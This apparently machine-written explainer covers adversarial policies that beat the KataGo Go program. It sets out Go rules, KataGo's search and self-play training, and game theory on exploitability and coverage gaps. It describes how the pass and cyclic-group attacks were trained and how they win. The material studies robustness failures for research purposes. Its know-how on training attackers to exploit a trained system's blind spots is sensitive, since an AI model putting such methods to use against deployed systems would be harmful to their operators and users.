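# Adversarial policies against superhuman Go programs, and what they show about gaps in self-play training

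## Go, KataGo and the meaning of a coverage gap

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go. It learned by playing millions of games against itself, and it now plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program that beats KataGo in more than 97% of games, even when KataGo runs at settings well above the level of the best professionals. Yet most amateurs can beat this second program. One possible explanation is that KataGo's training hardly ever included the positions in which it fails, which would leave a *coverage gap*.

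### The rules that matter

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Once placed, stones do not move, and they leave the board only when captured. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a *group*. The empty points directly next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes all its stones.

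A group becomes safe by enclosing empty points, which Go players call *eyes*. Suppose White's group has one eye and Black has filled every liberty outside it. Black plays into the eye, takes the last liberty and captures the group. If the group has two separate eyes, this attack fails because Black can fill only one per turn, and a lone stone in either eye has no liberties and captures nothing. A group with two eyes is alive, while one that cannot make two eyes, escape or save itself by capturing surrounding stones is dead, even if its stones are still on the board.

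Sometimes two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes. Each player then fills the other's liberties in a race to capture first. In the simplest case, the group with more liberties wins, and if the counts are equal, the player whose turn it is wins. A black group with four liberties loses to a white group with six even if Black moves first, because Black needs six moves and White needs only four. KataGo's most-studied defeats involve such a race. The attacking program lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a large ring, called a *cyclic group*, and then closes in on the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group in time.

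Captures can also repeat. In a *ko*, Black captures a single stone and White could restore the earlier position by recapturing, so the rules forbid White to do so immediately. A *superko* rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) distinguish a positional version, which compares only the stones, from a situational version, which also considers whose turn it is. One of their attacks on KataGo depends on a recapture that superko forbids.

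A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a short rule set that suits computers, each player scores one point for every stone of their colour on the board and one for every empty point that "reaches" only that colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of empty points connects it to a stone of that colour. *The game of Go*, the web page presenting these rules, credits this idea to John Tromp. White also receives fixed compensation for moving second, called *komi*, which was 6.5 points in Wang and colleagues' matches.

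Tromp-Taylor scoring differs from human play mainly in how it treats dead stones. People agree at the end of the game which stones are dead and remove them before counting, but Tromp-Taylor scoring has no such step. A dead black stone left inside White's area counts for Black, and the empty points around it reach both colours and count for nobody, so White has to capture it before passing. Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified version, which clears enemy stones from areas that would stay safe even if their owner passed on every turn. In *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, KataGo's developer David Wu, writing under his online name lightvector, explains the reason for training programs under rules of this family. A program can play on and capture every dead stone without changing the result, which settles the status of each group automatically. The Tromp-Taylor rules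 are not widely used among people, according to the British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules*.

### How KataGo chooses a move

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the neural network and the search that KataGo combines. The network receives the position of the stones, the last five moves, the rules in force and a few hand-made features, including markers for stones with one, two or three liberties. For groups with four or more liberties, the network has to compute the count itself.

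The network has two main outputs. Its *policy head* assigns a probability to every possible move, as a fast guess about which moves are worth considering. Its *value head* estimates the chance that the player to move will win. KataGo can play from the policy head alone, but it normally looks ahead first, using Monte Carlo tree search.

The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step starts from the current position and walks down through continuations that the search has already examined. At every position along the way it follows the move $c$ for which this sum is largest:

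$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of all positions examined so far after that move, $P(c)$ is the probability the policy head assigns to it, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has chosen it. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability that the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position, evaluates it with the network, and updates the averages along the path.

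An example with invented numbers shows how much the search depends on the policy head. The search has spent 100 steps on a position, 80 of them on a move with an average value of 0.60 and a policy probability of 50%. That move's sum is about 0.67. A second move has had one step, with a value of 0.50. If the policy head gives the second move 10%, its sum is 1.05 and the search tries it next. At 2%, its sum is only 0.61, so the search passes over it for now.

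Each step is a *visit*, and the number of visits per move is the usual measure of how far a program looks ahead. When the visits run out, KataGo generally plays the move that received the most. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of the network they attacked at several visit settings, using the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. Without search, the network was rated about 2,740, the level of a weak professional. With eight visits it ranked among the top 500 players in the world, and with 512 it was rated about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. They estimated that its play became superhuman at around 128 visits, though Tseng and colleagues later put the threshold at 64.

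Search corrects the network's mistakes only when it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, or the end of the game. If the value head gives a 99% chance of winning in every position until a large group is captured, the average over those positions will also be close to 99%. KataGo will change its move only if the search gets past the capture often enough to lower the average.

### How KataGo learns

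KataGo's training uses no human games. It starts from random play and repeats a loop. The program plays both sides of a game and searches before each move. It records how the search divided its visits among the possible moves and, once the game is over, who won. Training then adjusts the network so that the policy head predicts the division of visits and the value head predicts the winner. Leaving out some auxiliary terms, the quantity that training minimises in Wu's paper comes to

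$$1.5\,\log\frac{1}{q}\;+\;\sum_{c} s(c)\,\log\frac{1}{P(c)}\;+\;0.00003\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the value head gave to the actual result, so the first term is large when the value head gave a high probability to the wrong result. In the second term, $s(c)$ is the share that the search gave to move $c$, and $P(c)$ is again the policy head's probability for that move. This term is smallest when the two agree. The last term keeps the network's weights $w$ small. Search usually finds better moves than the policy head alone, so training the network to match its own search improves it. The next search then starts from better guesses, and the cycle repeats.

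Wu added several techniques that reduce the computation needed for self-play training. KataGo searches deeply on only about a quarter of its turns and records only those, so it finishes more games for the value head to learn from. The network also predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game, so after a loss, training can target the part of the board it misjudged.

All the training data in this loop comes from KataGo's own play. In the 2019 run, a new network took over self-play if it won at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one, so promotion also depended only on games between versions of KataGo. Training used a moving window of recent data, which by the end held about 22 million of the 241 million positions, so the unusual games of early, weak versions dropped out as the program improved.

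Wu knew that self-play tends to be narrow and deliberately widened it. The search adds random noise to the policy head's suggestions at the current position. Board sizes, komi and details of the rules vary from game to game. In 5% of games Black may receive extra stones, another 5% branch off into highly unusual openings, and in 2.5% of positions the program tries an alternative move to learn how to answer it. Wu said the aim was to cover positions "that would not occur in self-play", such as those that arise from human mistakes. These measures disturb a game for one or a few moves, and then both sides go back to playing as well as they can. None of them makes one side follow a bad plan for a whole game, which is how the programs that beat KataGo play.

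The original run lasted 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Later runs were far larger. Volunteers have contributed computing time since November 2020, and by autumn 2026 they had added 106 million training games, according to KataGo's *About This Run*. The volunteer project began moving self-play to transformer networks, a newer design, in August 2026. The KataGo networks attacked by Wang and colleagues and by Tseng and colleagues date from 2022 to 2024 and use the older convolutional design, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board.

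Two papers estimate the compute used to train the 2022 network in V100 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day of computation on an Nvidia V100 chip). In 2023, Wang and colleagues scaled up the documented compute of an earlier run, 6,730 GPU-days, by the number of training samples and got a lower bound of 15,881. Tseng and colleagues later estimated 21,681, because they assigned more compute to the later samples, which larger networks and longer searches had produced. The cyclic attack used about 2,223 GPU-days, which is 14% of the victim's training compute by the first estimate and 10% by the second.

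### What a coverage gap is

A coverage gap is a set of situations that an opponent can bring about through legal play but that occur too rarely in training for the system to learn from those occurrences how to handle them. Let $d_{\text{train}}(S)$ be the share of training games that enter a set of situations $S$, and let $d_{\sigma}(S)$ be the share of the finished program's games against an opponent $\sigma$ that enter $S$. There is a gap at $S$ if $d_{\text{train}}(S)$ is too small to learn from and some opponent $\sigma$ can make $d_{\sigma}(S)$ large through legal play.

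Requiring the opponent to play legally excludes some well-known failures. Wang and colleagues discuss one in which Lan and colleagues made KataGo play badly at low visits by adding two specially chosen moves to the board. The altered record made it look as if KataGo had just chosen a poor move. No opponent can dictate KataGo's moves, so a failure on such a board does not by itself reveal a gap. KataGo's own habits matter for the same reason. A ring of its stones belongs to a gap only because an opponent can induce KataGo to build it.

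Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, and the network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games. Almost every position in the middle of a game is therefore new to it, so "rarely visited" cannot refer to exact positions. The network still plays nearly all of these positions superbly because what it learned from other positions carries over, and a gap does harm only where that learning does not carry over.

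It therefore helps to distinguish between a situation missing from the training data, a network that fails to generalise to that situation, and a network that could not represent the right answer whatever it trained on. For example, a learner might see examples of $y = x^2$ with $x$ between 0 and 1 and then have to give $y$ at $x = 5$. If it has learned to square $x$, it answers 25 despite having no data near 5. If it has fitted a wavy curve that passes through all the examples, it may answer −300, which is a failure to generalise. Extra examples around 5 would correct the answer there but might leave it just as wrong at 50. A learner that can fit only straight lines could not follow the curve over the whole range, however many examples it saw.

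In Go, too, adding training examples helps show why a network fails. A network that cannot represent the correct answer will keep making errors on the positions it trains on, however many are added. If it learns the added positions but still fails on close variants, it generalises poorly. If a modest number of examples also fixes the variants, the main problem was a shortage of data. These causes are not always easy to separate in practice, because a network may be able to represent an answer but never learn it through the usual training.

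The language of the field somewhat blurs the distinction between what a network has learned and what it could learn. Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily. The phrase describes what the trained networks had learned and does not rule out that the same networks could do better with different weights. They also name efficient generalisation and diversity in training as the two things still missing.

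### Adversarial policies and non-transitivity

Ordinary opponents may never find a gap, since good players have little reason to steer towards strange positions. An *adversarial policy* is a way of playing trained to make one particular opponent, the *victim*, fail, and it need not be good against anyone else. During a game of Go, it can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

A program can beat KataGo by playing better, for example because it trained for longer or searches more deeply. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues tracked how much computation the adversary used and looked for *non-transitivity*, a pattern in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. They found that the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. A program that beat KataGo through general skill would have beaten the amateurs too.

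Elo ratings cannot represent such a cycle. They give each player a single number $R$ and predict that A will score $1/(1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400})$ against B. To match the cycle, the adversary would need a higher rating than KataGo, KataGo a higher rating than the amateur, and the amateur a higher rating than the adversary, which is impossible. The estimates of KataGo's strength given above assume transitivity, as Wang and colleagues say of their own calculation. They are good evidence of how KataGo fares against opponents who try to play well, but poor evidence of how it fares against one trained only to beat it. The KataGo project's own ratings have a similar limit. The project warns that they may be mildly inflated because its networks play rating games only against each other, although it mixes many versions to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. A weakness that all those versions share and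 none exploits would not show up in the ratings.

Non-transitivity shows that the adversary has found a weakness particular to KataGo, but not what caused that weakness. Missing training data, poor generalisation or a network unable to represent the answer could each produce the same cycle.

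## What self-play guarantees in theory

A program that trains against itself always faces an opponent that profits from its mistakes, which gives some reason to hope that self-play will remove any weakness an adversary could use. Wang and colleagues describe this hope and note that theory seems to support it, because idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training differs from those versions in several ways, some of which matter more in Go than others.

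### Exploitability

Go is a *zero-sum* game, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Let $V(\mu,\nu)$ be the average payoff to the first player when that player follows strategy $\mu$ and the opponent follows $\nu$. If both play perfectly, the first player receives $V^*$, the *value* of the game. The *exploitability* of $\mu$ is how far its user can fall below that value against the worst possible opponent:

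$$\text{expl}(\mu)=V^*-\min_{\nu}V(\mu,\nu)$$

An opponent strategy that achieves this minimum is a *best response* to $\mu$. A strategy with zero exploitability guarantees its user at least the value of the game against any opponent. If both players use such strategies, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*.

If a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and each side takes Black in half of the games, the value of the game is 0.5 by symmetry, so exploitability lies between 0 and 0.5. An adversary that wins 97% of its games against KataGo leaves KataGo with an average score of 0.03, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47. Wang and colleagues point out that this is a lower bound, because a better adversary may exist. Nobody can compute the exact figure for a game as large as Go. A failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe, because a better attack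 might succeed.

### Fictitious play

The simplest form of self-play trains each new strategy to beat the previous one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, so it never improves even though each strategy beats the one before it.

In 1951 George Brown proposed a different procedure, *fictitious play*, in which each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's average play so far. If the opponent's record is 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the best reply is paper. As paper accumulates in the player's own record, the opponent's best reply shifts to scissors. Both records drift towards one third of each move, a mix that nobody can exploit. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that, in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the payoff each player's average strategy guarantees converges to the value of the game.

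The UCLA lecture notes *Approximating the Solution* work through a game with three options per side and a value of 0.5. After 13 rounds, the first player's average strategy guaranteed a payoff of 0.385, so its exploitability was 0.115. After 91 rounds, it guaranteed 0.484, with an exploitability of 0.016. The average strategy improves slowly, and some rounds make it worse.

The guarantee applies only to the average. In one exercise in the notes, a player chooses the best reply to the opponent's record in every round. An opponent who knows this can predict each choice and hold the player to a payoff of zero from then on, although the value of the game is about 0.59. Over time, the player still makes each choice with the optimal frequency, but in an order the opponent can foresee.

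Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, carried the procedure over to games with many moves. Leaving out a term for small disturbances, each round updates a player's average strategy $\Pi$ as follows:

$$\Pi_{t+1}=(1-\alpha_{t+1})\,\Pi_t+\alpha_{t+1}\,B_{t+1}$$

Here $B_{t+1}$ is a best response to the opponent's current average, and $\alpha_{t+1}$ is its weight. The best responses may be approximate, provided their error shrinks to zero over time. The weights must also shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum grows without limit, so that later rounds can still correct earlier ones. One version works through every state of the game in every round. Another plays sample games and learns the best responses by reinforcement learning, which requires enough exploration to discover what works against the opponent's average play.

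### What KataGo's training leaves out

KataGo's training follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. This training does not meet three conditions of the convergence results: that each new policy is a best response to the average of past opponents, that the error in value estimates shrinks to zero, and that training visits every relevant state.

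KataGo trains by playing against its current self, and its search assumes that the opponent will choose moves as KataGo would. Each round of training makes it somewhat better against that one opponent, which is much less than a best response to all its past versions. The moving window of training data includes games from several recent versions, but in each game a version played against itself.

How much the averaging matters depends on the game. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, trained neural networks by fictitious self-play on Leduc Hold'em, a six-card poker game. Their method came close to an equilibrium when each agent learned its average strategy from a sample of its whole past behaviour, but diverged when they replaced that sample with a sliding window of recent behaviour. But poker players hide their cards and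 have to randomise, so a mixture of strategies may be the only safe way to play. In Go both players see everything, and a perfect strategy can pick one move in each position.

Self-play in Go would not need the averaging if the other two conditions held. Suppose that in each round a program evaluated every position exactly, given how both sides currently play, and then switched to the best move in every position. After one round it would play correctly in positions at most one move from the end, after two rounds in positions at most two moves from the end, and so on back to the empty board. The final strategy would have no weaknesses. So in Go, the more serious departures from the theory are the inexact values and the positions that training does not visit.

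These two problems can reinforce each other. KataGo's value head learns to predict who wins when *both* sides play like KataGo. Suppose it overrates a large ring of stones, and the search for the other side also gives a low value to attacking the ring. The opponent then doesn't attack, the owner of the ring wins, and the result seems to confirm the wrong evaluation. Training may then include many games with rings but lack the games that would correct the error, in which an opponent surrounds and captures the ring.

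### The dispute over non-transitive cycles

Rock-paper-scissors shows that self-play can go round in circles. Whether this also happens among strong Go players is disputed. (These cycles have nothing to do with cyclic groups of stones.)

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, treat a game as a function $\phi(v,w)$ that is positive when agent $v$ beats agent $w$. In a transitive game each agent has a rating $f$, and the result depends only on the difference:

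$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)$$

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play works in the transitive part because a new version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents are exactly offset by its losses against others, so self-play may make no progress. In one of their examples, the agents are points on a disc and each beats the points up to half a turn ahead of it, so a learner that keeps beating its predecessor only moves round the disc.

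They also warn that a learner can be misled by the limited set of opponents it has met. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that rock is useless, because it loses to paper, and would learn otherwise only after seeing scissors. Similarly, an agent that seems to lose to everyone may belong to a cycle that the learner has only partly seen. The program that beats KataGo fits this description, because it looks like a hopeless beginner against ordinary Go players.

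Still, Balduzzi and colleagues list Go and chess among the successes of self-play, and they associate cycles mainly with games that have hidden information or simultaneous moves. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued that in games people play for their skill, cycles become rarer as skill rises. They compare the set of strategies to a spinning top, whose height stands for skill and whose width stands for the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The spinning top is wide in the middle and narrows to a point at perfect play. If they are right, self-play might get stuck early in training but should have little trouble later, when a few different opponents would be enough to cover the remaining styles.

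The evidence for the spinning top's wide middle is different in kind from the evidence for its narrow tip. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, each strategy encodes its number in its early moves. The two players then look up the pair of numbers in a table to see which of them should lose on purpose. Such strategies are possible in theory, but nobody would play them, and Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the middle of the spinning top.

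"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" supports its claim about the strongest players with experiments. These sampled about 1,000 agents per game, most of them standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds, and played them all against each other. Cycles were most extensive at middling skill and shrank towards the top. However, the Go boards were only 3×3 and 4×4, and no agent had trained to beat one particular opponent, so the sample was unlikely to contain anything like the adversary that beats KataGo.

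That adversary is hard to fit into the simplest version of the theory, in which strategies form layers and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A cycle can then exist only within a layer, so KataGo, the adversary and the amateur who beats the adversary must all share one. A professional who beats the amateur and loses to KataGo must be in it too. This layer would hold most of the range of human skill, and the theory could not predict which players in it beat which others.

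Czarnecki and colleagues also give a looser version, in which a stronger group of strategies at least breaks even against a weaker group if it can mix its members freely, though any single member may lose. The Go results don't contradict this version, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a single program such as KataGo. The results also don't refute the claim about the very top of the skill range, since a perfect strategy has no losing match-ups. They do show that KataGo, despite its high rating, is still far from perfect play. Czarnecki and colleagues had warned that reinforcement learning can find very weak strategies that beat the required opponents but are themselves highly exploitable, and KataGo's adversary fits that description.

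### What the data must cover when there is an opponent

Coverage gaps have a precise counterpart in *offline* learning, where a learner receives a fixed set of recorded games and cannot play any more. If the learner has no opponent, the records only need to cover the best behaviour, because the learner can treat whatever is missing as bad and avoid it. This caution doesn't work against an opponent, who can steer the game into the missing situations.

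Let $\mu^*$ and $\nu^*$ be the equilibrium strategies of the two players. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) gives an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium if the records cover what happens when $\mu^*$ meets every strategy of the second player and when $\nu^*$ meets every strategy of the first. The paper also proves that no weaker condition is enough in general, so records of games between $\mu^*$ and $\nu^*$ alone are not enough.

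Their proof uses a game in which each player has two options. The records show the payoff to the first player in three of the four cases:

| | Second player chooses $b_1$ | Second player chooses $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First player chooses $a_2$ | not recorded: 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is $a_1$ against $b_1$, with a value of 0.25. If it is 1, the equilibrium is $a_2$ against $b_2$, with a value of 0.75. The records include both pairs, but the learner cannot tell from them which is the equilibrium, however many more games of the same three kinds are added. Whatever two strategies the learner proposes, their exploitabilities add up to at least 0.25 in one of the two possible games. In both games, the missing payoff is for a pair in which only one player has left the equilibrium. Cui and Du note that the result also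 holds for turn-based games.

They measure how well the data cover such departures with a ratio, which in simplified form is

$$C^*=\max_{s,\mu,\nu}\left\{\frac{d_{\mu^*,\nu}(s)}{d_{\text{data}}(s)},\;\frac{d_{\mu,\nu^*}(s)}{d_{\text{data}}(s)}\right\}$$

Here $s$ is a situation together with the moves made in it, $d_{\text{data}}(s)$ is how often it occurs in the records, and $d_{\mu^*,\nu}(s)$ is how often it occurs when $\mu^*$ plays $\nu$. In turn-taking games, the number of recorded games their algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C^*$. If an opponent can bring about a situation a thousand times as often as it occurs in the data, the learner may need a thousand times as many games.

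The comparison with KataGo is inexact. Self-play keeps producing new games, and in principle a program that encounters a gap in its play can learn from it. This advantage shrinks when both sides share the same misjudgement and neither tries the move that would expose it. KataGo also has the rules of Go built in and can search positions unseen in training, whereas Cui and Du's learner must infer the effect of each move from the records. Their analysis treats every state separately, so nothing learned in one carries over to another, while KataGo depends on such carry-over. Their result concerns what data are enough for every possible game, so it does not prove that KataGo's data were insufficient for Go. It does explain why millions of games between good players can leave a program unprepared for an opponent who plays differently.

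### How a large error can stay invisible

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that KataGo's value head is exactly right everywhere except in one kind of position, where its error is 0.9. It might give the owner of a ring a 95% chance of winning when the true chance is 5%. Suppose also that such positions occur in 0.05% of self-play games. Counting the error once per game, the average error in self-play is

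$$0.0005\times 0.9=0.00045$$

An adversary that reaches these positions in 97% of its games raises the average to

$$0.97\times 0.9\approx 0.87$$

Only the network's opponent differs between the two cases. These positions occur 1,940 times as often in games against the adversary as in self-play.

An average error of 0.00045 leads to little change in the network during training. KataGo's logarithmic training penalty hardly helps, because such positions are so rare. Giving the wrong winner a 99% chance incurs a penalty of about 4.6, which adds only 0.0023 to the average. The test matches between versions would not reveal the problem either, since only about one 200-game match in ten would contain such a position.

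Yet 0.05% of the roughly 57 million games behind the network that Wang and colleagues attacked would be 28,500 games. A human player would need far fewer examples to learn how to defend a ring. If the real frequency were anywhere near this invented one, lack of data could hardly be the whole explanation, and one would also have to ask what the network learned from those games and whether they contained any real attacks on the ring. (A later section takes up how often cyclic groups occur in practice.)

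### Three explanations and their predictions

Three possible causes of KataGo's failures remain. The first is a shortage of data. The second is the network's architecture. A convolutional network works from small neighbourhoods, so it may be poor at following a group all the way round a large ring, or at applying what it has learned about one ring to another. The third is self-play itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against an opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration, and that the program settles on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on cyclic groups.

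Researchers can test these explanations by adding positions to the training data, by changing the architecture while keeping self-play, or by training against more varied opponents. Tseng and colleagues tried a defence of each kind. If only one of the explanations were true, the results should look roughly like this:

| Cause | Positions added | Architecture changed | Opponents varied |
|---|---|---|---|
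| Too little data | The known attack and its close variants stop working | The weakness remains | Helps if the new opponents bring about the missing positions |
| Network architecture | The program handles the added positions at best, and variants still beat it | The weakness disappears or takes a different form | Helps little against variants |
| Self-play itself | The known attack stops working, but unrelated weaknesses remain | The weakness remains | The program also resists attacks it did not meet in training |

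Some outcomes fit more than one row. If an attack still works after training on added positions, the architecture may be at fault, or the positions may have been too few or too similar. If the new attack doesn't involve a ring, that suggests self-play leaves gaps in many places. KataGo plays on from the added positions against itself, so if neither side finds the right way to attack the ring, the extra games can repeat the original mistake.

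Changing the architecture gives a clearer result if the weakness disappears. If the weakness remains, the test rules out only causes specific to the old design, since both designs may have difficulty with rings. Training against varied opponents tests self-play most directly, but it also exposes the program to new positions. Separating the two effects would require giving a second program the same positions through ordinary self-play and comparing how well both programs resist newly trained adversaries.

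## Programs trained to beat KataGo

A program can learn an approximate best response to KataGo by playing against it, though nobody can compute an exact one. Wang and colleagues trained two such programs. The first won because KataGo passed too early, but only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. After they blocked that weakness, the second learned to capture large rings of stones, and it still won most of its games when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

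### What the attacker can do

The victim's weights do not change during the attack in these experiments. The attacker can feed any position into the victim's network and read the outputs, but cannot see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program, whether open-source or commercial, has this kind of access.

Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weaknesses, because Go is too complex to play perfectly. They expected these weaknesses to be hard to find, since self-play should already have removed the easy ones. They therefore judged an attack by how much computation it needed as well as by how often it won.

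### How the adversary learns

The adversary trains the way KataGo did, with two changes. It plays every game against the victim, a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learns only from its own turns, because learning from the victim's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo. Wang and colleagues call this *victim-play*.

The adversary also needs a different search. KataGo's search picks the opponent's moves the same way it picks its own, so an adversary using it would reject any trap that it could itself escape. Wang and colleagues' version keeps the usual rule on the adversary's turns, but on the victim's turns it samples a move from the victim's policy head. If KataGo gives a move a probability of 30%, the search follows that move about 30% of the time.

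Suppose a trap has only one correct reply and KataGo's policy head gives that reply a probability of 2%. An ordinary search that finds the reply keeps choosing it for the opponent, so it values the trap at close to zero. The adversarial search follows the reply in only 2% of cases and values the trap at about 0.98. This estimate is good if KataGo plays without search, but too high if KataGo searches and finds the reply.

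A *recursive* variant removes this error by running KataGo's full search at each of the victim's turns. This takes far more computation, and the amount grows in proportion to the victim's visits. An adversary with 600 visits would need roughly 2.5 million network evaluations per move against a victim with 4,096. Wang and colleagues therefore trained both adversaries with the sampling variant and used the recursive one only for particular tests.

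The adversary's network is small, and one evaluation takes about 2% of the computation that KataGo's network needs. Its weights start at random, partly because the attacker cannot copy KataGo's and partly because a random start encourages exploration and makes the result less likely to be just a stronger ordinary player. A random network loses almost every game against KataGo, so at first it learns little from who won. KataGo's additional training targets help because even a lost game shows which player owned each point at the end.

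Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. The first adversary played six KataGo networks without search, starting with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and moved on to the next whenever it won more than half of its games. The second adversary's curriculum had 28 stages and began with a much earlier and smaller network. Once this adversary reached the strongest network, the victim's search increased in steps from 2 to 131,072 visits, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

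### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of Wang and colleagues' estimate for KataGo's training.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the paper, describes a strategy in which the adversary secures one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones and win by a wide margin, but it passes while they are still on the board. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the adversary scores its corner, and its scattered stones keep KataGo from scoring the empty points around them.

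Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and it won the other three, in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move in each game, its value head gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. On average, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's own small network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the games, and it won 98.8%.

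A neural network of this type can therefore evaluate these positions correctly. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged them because the games were so unlike those in its self-play. The comparison with the adversary's network supports that explanation over an architectural limit, although the adversary's network had an easier task because it only had to judge one unusual kind of game.

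Simple scripted strategies did much worse than the trained adversary, so strange moves alone do not explain its success. The best scripted strategy played random moves as close to the edge as possible. It won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, mostly because of komi, and almost never won as Black.

A small amount of search protects KataGo against the pass attack. When KataGo used eight visits, the adversary won 15% of games with the sampling search and 88% with the recursive one. At 16 visits the recursive version won 8%, and at 32 or more the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the first version of the study, reported in its 2022 abstract a win rate above 50% against KataGo using enough search to be nearly superhuman. The lower figures come from later tests with settings closer to normal match play.

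### The objection about scoring

Some Go players objected that the adversary was winning on a technicality. One commenter in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that KataGo would have won under the rules people use, because the players would have removed the scattered stones as dead. On this view KataGo was right to pass, because it is meant to help people play and study ordinary Go.

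Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules that it had trained on and that its network receives as an input. KataGo's developer, David Wu, told them that games under these exact rules made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20% including variants with irrelevant differences. KataGo has optional settings that make it pass earlier, as people do, but these were off. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers added that KataGo would not have won the sample games under any area-scoring rules it has ever supported. These rules remove dead stones only from completely safe areas, and KataGo's area was not yet completely safe.

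Another participant in the LessWrong discussion accepted most of this but doubted that KataGo had had much opportunity to learn the lesson, because self-play might contain very few positions where passing throws away a won game. The same participant doubted that fixing this coverage gap would be worthwhile, because the network would have to use capacity on positions that a few visits of search already handle.

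This weakness matters little in practice because hardly anyone runs KataGo with so few visits. But KataGo did lose under the rules used, and the loss showed that its network could rate a win as almost certain one move before defeat.

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could no longer lose in this way. The protected version may pass only when it has no legal move outside areas that are already completely safe. The pass adversary lost all 1,600 games against it. The change weakened KataGo only slightly, since the protected version won about 46% of its games against the original, both without search and at 2,048 visits.

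This protection introduced a new weakness, though. In a *seki*, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever fills one of them first loses stones. Passing is often correct, but the protected version has to play on and loses its group. Wang and colleagues trained another adversary, starting from the weights of an early KataGo network, and it learned to set up such positions. This adversary consistently beat the protected version but lost to the original.

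### The cyclic attack

The main adversary started from random weights and trained against the protected version. It found a different strategy, which also works against the original KataGo. An expert Go player on the research team analysed in detail one game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

White's opening moves were poor. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chances of winning at more than 90%, and a strong human player in the same position would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to Black.

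At move 74, White began to use the apparently dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, Black's stones formed a ring around them, while White slowly surrounded the ring from outside. Black could have saved the ring at any point before move 189 and would then have won by a huge margin. The analyst thought that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the necessary move. Black played elsewhere, and White's move 189 made the capture unavoidable. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black could not recover.

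In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed shortly before the capture, often only one move before it.

The adversary developed this strategy gradually. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo playing without search by attacking large groups with few liberties, most of which were not rings. It surrounded them with kos and with stones that KataGo could capture on its next move. KataGo would then fill one of its last two liberties to connect its stones, and lose the whole group. This method won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. After about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings, but it beat KataGo consistently at higher visit counts only towards the end of its 545 million steps.

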